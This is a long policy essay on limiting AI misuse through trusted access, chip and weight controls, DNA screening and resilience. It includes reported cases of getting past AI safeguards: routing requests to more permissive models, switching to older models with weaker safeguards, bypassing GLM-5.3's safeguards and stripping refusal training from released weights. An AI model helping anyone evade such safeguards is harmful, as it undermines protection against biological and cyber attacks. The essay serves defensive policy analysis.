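Trusted access requires customers to reveal a lot. A drug company might disclose an unpublished compound in its questions, and a security team might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. Providers can reduce the intrusion by keeping records only for the most sensitive capabilities and limiting which employees can read them, but Anthropic is probably right that investigators can't do much without some records. OpenAI does not give Daybreak customers zero data retention by default, and those who have it must set up what the company calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

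Excluding honest researchers seems to me a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said that biologists and chemists would still have to use Opus models for their research. A large drug company with a compliance department can meet OpenAI's requirements easily enough, but a two-person laboratory may have nobody to run a programme against insider threats. DJI's unlocking rules similarly held up emergency services.

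Providers have made some concessions. Anthropic reduced its false alarms, and its *Rare disease research grants* says projects that run into the biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions. These exemptions help researchers who know to ask for them. Universities or public health agencies could vouch for small laboratories, so that each laboratory wouldn't need its own compliance staff.

These programmes also give companies a great deal of power over who can do research with the best tools. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend biology access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. A company needs to act quickly if it suspects misuse, but it could be required to give reasons and hear an appeal within a few days of suspending access.

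Giving governments this power would not necessarily make its use fairer. In June 2026 the Trump administration decided which customers could use OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to O'Brien, OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default. An independent body that heard appeals against both companies and governments would be better, though it would need people with enough technical knowledge to judge the cases.

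### What if another provider is less strict?

A researcher refused by one company can try another. The developer of the chikungunya platform did this automatically for his customers by sending biology requests to competitors' more permissive models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

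The less strict model can therefore come from the same company. The bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. If a provider guards its newest model but not an older one, it limits misusers to the older model's abilities, but the older model available to them is more capable with every generation.

This displacement still has some value when the alternative model is much weaker. A hacker may need more attempts, and a biologist may get editing help instead of expert advice. If the alternative is nearly as good, the strict company loses a customer with very little benefit to the public.

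Common rules could help, but the existing ones do little to prevent misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues find relatively little in the EU's AI Act about malicious misuse of agents. A voluntary code of practice calls for extensive measures to prevent it, but they warn that leaving so much to providers' discretion could weaken the limits on agents. Companies that want the customers their competitors refuse are also the least likely to sign a voluntary code.

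Providers can also warn one another about particular operations. Anthropic, for example, shared its findings with the AI companies affected by the chikungunya platform. Such warnings work best when they describe how an operation behaves, because a list of banned accounts may be out of date within days.

A common standard would do the most good among the few companies whose models are close to the best, because a misuser loses little by switching between them. It doesn't have to start with every company that hosts a model.

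## Would limits on model weights and chips fail as drone export controls did?

A company that hosts a model can refuse a customer, but someone with a copy of an open-weight model and the chips to run it doesn't need the company. Governments could try to limit weights and chips, as they tried to limit drone parts. Limits on the chips used to train the best models should work better than the drone controls did, because few companies make those chips and a developer needs enormous numbers of them. Limits on the chips used to run a finished model would probably fail as badly as the drone controls did. Released weights are harder to control than drones, because nobody can recall them and they never crash or wear out.

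### The case for non-proliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make a detailed case for such limits. They argue that governments have kept nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists by controlling the ingredients and the knowledge. They want to do the same for AI that could help someone engineer a virus or attack a power grid, by protecting three things.

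Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also detect which country it was in, and shut down if it left that country or missed a regular authorisation from its supplier.

Companies would also guard the weights of their most dangerous models well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible, because the effort would take years and drive away the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. They worry more about public release and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills.

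The last part is safeguards on the models themselves, such as filters and identity checks, which depend on a company controlling access.

Their main evidence for controlling chips is a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its benchmark results. They conclude that restricting chips would substantially limit what terrorists could do. The correlation is good evidence that building a better model takes more computing power, but much weaker evidence about how much a terrorist would need two years from now to match today's best model.

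### Toner's reply

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that even one could be disastrous. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she rejects the goal of indefinitely preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading.

She distinguishes frontier policies, which apply to whichever models are the most advanced at the time, from fixed-capability policies, which try to control a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government enforcing a frontier policy has only a few huge projects to watch. Under a fixed-capability policy, it has to watch more people and machines every year, because once one company has built a model with the ability, other developers can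 match it for less and less money. Preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability policy, because instructions for making smallpox stay dangerous even after a better model comes out.

Toner illustrates this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks chip controls are similarly useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but could realistically limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

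Her alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the release of openly available models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner. Trials that measure uplift help researchers make these forecasts.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports short delays, and she finds that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. The hard cases are capabilities that would spread before defences were ready. A software company can fix a flaw within weeks, but no country can prepare for an engineered pandemic that quickly. I think Hendrycks and colleagues are right to want a ban on releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. Toner's argument about cost still applies, though, so the ban would delay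 the problem rather than solve it. Toner acknowledges that if AI advances very quickly, there may be too little time to prepare to avoid catastrophe.

### How long is the buffer?

Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking after about four to seven months. Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The best open-weight model on the hacking version of that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with a score of 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

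The six to seven months are counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was several weeks old by then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Zhipu would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. If Zhipu kept to that plan, the weights came out four to five months after the closed models that first reached the same level. This gap is a better measure of the buffer, because defenders lose their head start when the weights are released.

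*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, also measures the gap at release. It reports a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company.

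The gap has since stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a closed model from June with a Chinese model whose weights came out about five months later, in November.

The lag in general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best publicly available closed models when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can handle.

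These figures may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which may explain the difference. Companies that build closed models also have unreleased ones, so they may have reached each level earlier than the release dates suggest. That gives extra time to any defenders who get early access.

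A few months can also make a large difference in ability. According to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected defenders. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be reserved for well-meaning users. Uren was right that the restriction would not last. But according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and have a reason to defend its decision,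 and the defenders may not have fixed all the flaws they found. Still, if they fixed even a fraction of them, the restriction was useful despite lasting only a few months.

### How falling costs spread a capability

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $100,000 of computing today would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. Its price would fall from one that few individuals could afford to one that most people in rich countries could.

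AISI's hacking tests show costs falling at least as fast, though unevenly. AISI compared pairs of models by their price per task, using only tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that rate, the price would fall about 15-fold in a year. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These are advertised prices, and developers of closed models may charge larger margins, so the cost of the computing may have fallen less.

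Some serious attacks are already cheap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

Other kinds of misuse may not follow the benchmark trend. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a bank keeps improving its defences, so a hacker may need a better model every year just to get the same result. Computing is also only part of the cost. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $20,000 is for AI and the rest is for laboratory equipment, stolen accounts or staff. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would reduce the total only to about $81,500. And for tasks that no model can yet do, there is no price trend to extrapolate.

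The danger could also be greater than the trend implies. Toner points out that someone might discover a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking. There would then be almost no buffer before attackers could use that capability, because they would already have the weights.

### Distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A competitor can covertly do the same with a hosted model, copying some of its abilities without stealing its weights.

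In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, over nine times the February total, and another 23 million by Moonshot in the same months. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from vendors who had collected other people's conversations with Claude, so banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have cut off that supply.

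In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, and concluded that it had significantly reduced their development times and costs.

It is hard to say how much of the short lag is due to distillation. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the US government is a rival of China. The Chinese companies also have capable researchers who would have made progress without distillation.

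Even so, distillation weakens the protection that hosting provides. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because it learns to reason better in general. A classifier that blocks only dangerous questions can't prevent this. The distilled model also lacks Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has responded with classifiers that look for distillation, and Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

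Few armed groups or criminals would distil a model themselves, but they benefit when a company does it and releases the weights. This gives misusers another supplier, as a new drone factory would outside the countries that restrict exports.

### Applying the five tests

Training a leading model takes far more chips than running one, and a company can keep a model's weights secret or release them, so chips and weights each involve two separate cases. Several of the answers below are judgements rather than measurements.

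| Test | Chips for training | Chips for running models | Closed weights | Released weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The misuser cannot do without it | No, because other people train models and release them | Partly, but ordinary hardware is often enough | No, once an open-weight model is good enough | Partly, since a hosted model may do instead |
| Few suppliers control it | Yes | No | Yes, one company for each model | No, anyone with a copy can share it |
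| Someone can tell harmful use from ordinary use | Partly, since size is visible but purpose is not | Rarely | Yes, because ordinary customers don't copy weights | No |
| Someone can withdraw access | Only if the chips have a remote lock | Only on rented machines | Not after a theft | No |
| Replacement time is long | Yes, probably months or years | No, probably days | Months, until an open-weight model catches up | No, probably minutes or hours |

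#### Chips for training

The case for controlling training chips is that leading AI projects need so many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a company in Singapore might buy chips under a valid licence and secretly send them on to China. Buyers of drone parts used the same kind of intermediary, and some chip smuggling is likely to succeed too. A 1% leak of drones could supply every cartel in Mexico. But if a leading cluster needs 200,000 chips, smugglers who got 1% of that number past the controls would have only 2,000, far too few to compete with the largest training projects.

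Large data centres are also hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite images to reveal undeclared ones, although an image can't show what the chips inside are doing.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Such figures could miss smuggled chips, just as customs data missed drone parts declared as bicycles.

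Despite China's much smaller share, its best open-weight model is no more than a few months behind. American chip controls may still have lengthened the lag. But a shortage of chips can't fully explain it, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has easier access to chips than Moonshot does, but it may have tried less hard to build a leading model.

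Training controls therefore affect people who misuse models only indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models they later download. That delay could give a few extra months to prepare. Toner thinks such controls are more promising for limiting how many countries and companies can build the most advanced systems.

#### Chips for running models

The 2,000 smuggled chips were too few for a leading training project, but they would fill 250 machines with eight chips each. Those machines could run many agents at once, and many misusers would need only one machine.

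Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips take a year or less to match the best models. Someone who wants to misuse the latest large open-weight model still needs expensive machines, but someone who can wait a year may be able to use a gaming computer. Restricting gaming chips would affect millions of people to stop a few, the same problem that made it impractical to control small drone motors and cameras.

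Chips can also be rented from a cloud company, which, unlike the seller of a graphics card, can later cut off a customer's access. But the company may be unable to tell a security test from an attack without inspecting its customers' private work, and a customer it cuts off can try many other cloud companies. The reseller whom Anthropic banned over the chikungunya research was back within days, and replacing a cloud account probably takes about as long.

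Limiting these chips could still reduce the scale of misuse. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A lone hacker can afford many attempts at those prices, but a state that wanted to run tens of thousands of agents continuously would need a large supply of chips.

The location locks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for AI chips resemble DJI's geofencing, which Russian volunteers removed from many drones. A lock built into a chip's security hardware should be harder to remove than drone software, and the owner of a large data centre would have more to lose if inspectors caught them removing it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the locks to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to be perfect. Toner doubts that the locks would stop terrorists.

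#### Closed weights

Closed weights do well on the third test because no customer needs a copy. A company that sees an unexplained transfer of a huge file of weights can stop it without affecting anyone's ordinary work, whereas a supplier of drone motors never gets such a clear signal.

One successful theft would undo that advantage, since the company could not recall the copy. The thief would have the model without the monitoring and classifiers the company runs on its own computers. How much this matters depends on who steals it. If open-weight models lag by five months, a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights might gain a lead of about five months, and it would have reasons to keep them secret. An employee who put the same weights online would give everyone that lead.

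It therefore makes sense to focus first on insiders and less capable thieves, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Limiting how many employees can access the weights is much cheaper than defending against every foreign spy, and it guards against the leak that would help terrorists most.

#### Released weights

Safeguards in released models have been weak even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. Zhipu added safeguards to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A comparison by an independent laboratory would be more convincing, because Anthropic was testing a competitor's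 product, but SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the earlier GLM model.

The problem is worse because, according to AISI, people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers and account bans don't help, because they work only while the developer controls access. Hendrycks and colleagues describe safeguards that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to defeat them, but that result is little reassurance once an attacker can change the model itself.

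The last good opportunity for control is therefore when a developer decides whether to release a model's weights. Only a few companies train open-weight models close to the best, while thousands of factories and shops sell drone parts, so China would find it much easier to supervise those companies than to police every exporter of small motors. But a single release can supply the whole world, whereas a drone seller has to keep shipping drones.

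According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have covered Amazon's Ergo but not the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so people misusing models would have lost little. It would also have hurt ordinary users. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately and cheaply, and some safety research depends on them. Mozilla's examples of their use include a broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal.

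A rule limited to the most dangerous capabilities, like the proposed ban on releasing expert virologist models, would not affect those uses. It would need China's agreement to work. Zhipu's two-week delay was short, but the company gave selected security partners access before the public, so at least one leading Chinese developer has accepted that some models need a staged release. Other developers would have to accept this too, because a single developer that didn't could supply anyone who wanted to misuse such a model.

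## Which controls work whatever model the misuser has?

No AI company can refuse requests made to a downloaded model, so any remaining control has to act on something else. For drones, that was mostly explosives, because almost anyone could buy the aircraft but few people could arm it. AI agents have no single equivalent, because they can help with many kinds of harm. A biological attack needs physical material, and a thief has to turn stolen funds into money he can spend, but a spy needs only access to someone's computer system.

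### Synthetic DNA

Biologists often send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that this service could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by the mid-2000s private organisations had developed screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. The software looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A company can also check who the customer is.

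DNA suppliers can tell harmful orders from ordinary ones much better than drone-part suppliers can. A small motor looks the same whether it goes to a racing club or a cartel, but a DNA sequence reveals something about what the customer is making. The signal is imperfect, because vaccine researchers also order sequences from dangerous viruses, and AI may help someone design a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble a known one.

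Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was mostly voluntary until recently. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for a legal requirement. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that partly meets that request. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems with simulated attacks instead of relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

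The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. This resembles DJI's geofencing, except that the machine needs permission for each job.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. That should worry a university, but it won't deter a terrorist who doesn't rely on federal grants. The policy works against terrorists only if suppliers also screen their private customers, and NTI points out that nothing requires them to. Companies that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

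*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* in which biosecurity experts described other gaps in the US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but considers the exemption for short sequences a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy those back but don't have to. Scientists can also modify existing organisms without ordering the whole sequence.

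Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers. Other countries may follow even without a treaty. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, written before the November policy, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. She also describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand.

Even advocates of screening set goals that leave room for leaks. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would probably fail, but one who knew which suppliers were careless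 could go straight to them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Drone buyers were rarely unsure, because they could see which shops would sell to them.

DNA is therefore the closest equivalent to explosives, but its controls are newer and have larger gaps. The need for laboratory skill also seems to be an obstacle, since few novices in the trial finished the core tasks with or without AI. But nobody can take a skill away from someone who has it, and the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases were already trained. A novice might also pay a contract laboratory to do the difficult work, so those laboratories have as much reason to check their customers as DNA suppliers do.

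### Money and accounts

A gang can use an agent to break into a company in a day, but it still has to collect and launder the payment. If the break-in would otherwise take one week and the laundering takes three, the agent shortens the whole job only from 28 days to 22. The gang could attack more companies at once, but it would then need more people or accounts to move the money.

The spam trade depended heavily on a handful of banks. Cryptocurrency weakened that chokepoint, because a victim can pay a ransom without going through the criminal's bank. But a criminal who wants ordinary money usually has to convert the cryptocurrency, and an exchange that checks identities can freeze a suspicious deposit. Investigators can also trace transfers on public ledgers such as Bitcoin's.

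These checks work best against criminals who need the money soon. North Korea, which the FBI blames for the Binance theft, can afford to wait and to employ laundering specialists. Agents could also help with laundering, for example by managing many accounts at once. One of the criminals Anthropic caught had already got past identity checks on exchange websites. Financial controls don't stop attackers who want secrets, publicity or damage, such as the French-speaking activist, because they have no money to launder.

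Fraudsters also need a way to reach their victims. A model can write a thousand fake advertisements, but an advertising network still has to agree to show them. The French company that filled fake news sites with Claude's articles attracted very few readers. Phone companies, advertising networks and app stores control access to an audience, and they can see patterns across many accounts that a single victim can't.

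However, accounts are usually quick to replace, so closing them one at a time achieves little. Raising the cost of each new account may work better. Suppose a fraudster pays $50 to open an advertising account, makes $200 before the network closes it, and can repeat this all year. If identity checks and a deposit raise his cost to $300, he loses money every time, even though the network still can't recognise him when he returns. A small shop would have to pass the same checks, and stolen accounts would let some fraudsters avoid them.

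### Stolen passwords

Passwords are a poor equivalent to explosives because there are so many of them. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates collected login tokens for dozens of organisations within two days. A company can cancel a stolen token immediately once it notices the theft, but it may not notice right away, and the thief can then look for another employee to trick.

In the Binance theft, losing access to the first engineer's computer may have delayed the hackers by about three months, although they could have spent some of that time on other targets.

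Companies can make a stolen password less useful by requiring a hardware security key as well. They can also limit what each employee's account can reach, so that one mistake exposes less. These measures work whether the attacker uses a hosted model, an open-weight model or no model, because they change the system being attacked.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls controls like these "societal adaptation", which means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. The paper compares this to road safety, where speed limits and public campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths while people kept driving.

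They divide adaptation into three steps and illustrate them with spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message tailored to one person. Suppose the criminal uses AI to write to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal a weapon design and sell it to a foreign government.

Avoiding the harm means making the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the police can make punishment more likely. Defending against the harm means making the attempt fail once it happens. Staff can learn to recognise suspicious messages, software can warn them, and the manufacturer can let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

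Remedying the harm means limiting the damage after the criminal has got in. The manufacturer could keep some false designs on its servers, so the buyer can't be sure which designs are real. A government could discourage experienced staff from working for the foreign buyer, because a stolen document is often hard to use without someone who understands it.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples and don't estimate how well they work. The steps do help explain how a defence can succeed once and still fail overall. For example, Binance shut the hackers out of the first engineer's computer, but the hackers still had his colleagues' names.

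### Can resilience arrive in time?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. That chokepoint could fail suddenly if someone finds a much cheaper way to train a model, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared other defences.

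Their main evidence comes from computer security. Teenagers could bring down major websites on the early internet, and self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded with safer browsers and operating systems, better patching, and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Later, programs that search for flaws automatically far outperformed unaided humans. Anyone could get them for free, and defenders gained a great deal because they knew their own systems best.

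Kapoor and Narayanan also want to make the physical steps of a biological attack harder by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These controls would help even if the attacker never used AI, and they would not place the burden on every company that builds a model and every researcher who uses one.

Kapoor and Narayanan are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different from earlier technologies because its risks can surprise even its developers. In his view, this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on releasing some products. The strongest version of this objection is that an attacker can use a new ability as soon as it appears, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, while defenders may need time to get new laws, money and equipment.

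The DNA policy shows how slow that can be. The White House issued it 15 months after the deadline set by the president's executive order, and it won't be in full force until October 2027, more than two years after that deadline. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones at hacking about four to seven months later. The gap may be different in biology, but if it is roughly similar, a dangerous ability could spread several times faster than the government can put a fairly modest rule into effect.

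Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this. They say American policymaking is too slow and that resilience is harder to achieve than a restriction on a few companies, because it needs cooperation among many institutions. They still prefer resilience because they expect restrictions to gain only a few months unless governments keep tightening them.

Their case is convincing for most fraud and hacking, where people can recover from many failures and improve their defences over time. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions, so delaying the release of a dangerous model still makes sense there. Much of the work on defences could start now. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

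### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 researchers found several flaws in it that nobody seemed able to exploit, so its developers didn't fix them. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a team at the security company Calif, working with AI, developed attacks that did work in 2026. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and they spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

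Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Whittaker says the embargo largely held, so the news that something was wrong may have spread further than the technical details. But some attackers had a head start. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the public fixes.

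A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Japanese banks had gone offline as a precaution (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

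Smaller attacks succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributed to a Chinese hacker. The hacker found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 targets and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Two appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation. Dream found evidence that the hacker had used Claude Code and two Chinese AI services, DeepSeek and Kimi. If one service had refused to help, the hacker would still have had the other two, but a working fix on the firewalls would have blocked this route whichever model the hacker used.

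October's outcome is encouraging, but it is only moderate evidence that defenders can keep up. The flaws were hard to exploit, and Whittaker thinks the world was lucky. The people who found out how to exploit them also chose to warn the developers. If a criminal with an open-weight model had found out how first, the web hosts would not have had months to prepare. Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted, which is hard to judge because the precautions may have prevented attacks.

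### One patch, many systems

Millions of servers can share the same software flaw, so the PHP Foundation could write one patch and copy it to all of them at almost no cost. Drone defence has no close equivalent, because each net or jammer covers one small area and protecting a second road means buying another.

A software patch goes to potential victims, who have every reason to install it if it doesn't break anything else. DJI, by contrast, had to rely on drone owners to install its restrictions, and some of those owners were the misusers.

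However, a patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A large web host with engineers on duty can update thousands of servers overnight, but a school or hospital may have one technician, or an old program that stops working after an update. A firewall's owner may have to wait for the manufacturer to supply the fix.

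The people who write the patches are short of resources too. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors, even though some of the world's richest companies use PHP for free. AI may help write fixes as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to check that a fix won't break millions of websites.

Some systems can't get an official fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists corrected versions for the four newest branches of PHP, but version 8.1 and older versions won't get one. Owners of servers running those versions have to upgrade, find an unofficial fix or take the server offline.

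## Where does the comparison with drones mislead?

Comparing AI agents with drones probably leads us to underestimate how well hosted models can be controlled and how dangerous released models and lone attackers are. Based on drones alone, we would expect people to get around controls on a cheap dual-use product, but we would also expect policing and the difficulty of getting explosives to keep most individuals from doing much damage. Agents differ from drones in several ways that change this forecast.

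### Reasons to expect more misuse

Software costs almost nothing to copy and, unlike a drone, never wears out. In 2026 the security company ThreatBook discontinued its AI tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but copies maintained by others were still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Another AI hacking tool, ARTEX, disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal.

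The researchers counted internet addresses, so one user may appear several times, and some of the consoles may belong to legitimate security testers. Removing ARTEX from GitHub didn't stop it from spreading, though it might have spread faster if it had stayed there. A company that hosts a model can cut off the ARTEX users it catches, but not those who run the tool with an open-weight model.

An agent also supplies skill that its user would otherwise have to learn. An FPV drone pilot, by contrast, needs weeks or months of training, and a group that loses its pilot has to train another. When an AI model improves, everyone who can use it gets better results without practising. Armed groups took between about six months and six years to go from a first drone attack to regular use, and agents will probably spread faster than drones did in most of those groups. The difference in training matters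 less for physical tasks such as laboratory work.

One person can run many agents at once, but an FPV pilot normally flies one drone at one target. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that automating attacks with AI would weaken the trade-off attackers usually face between many crude attempts and a few carefully tailored ones.

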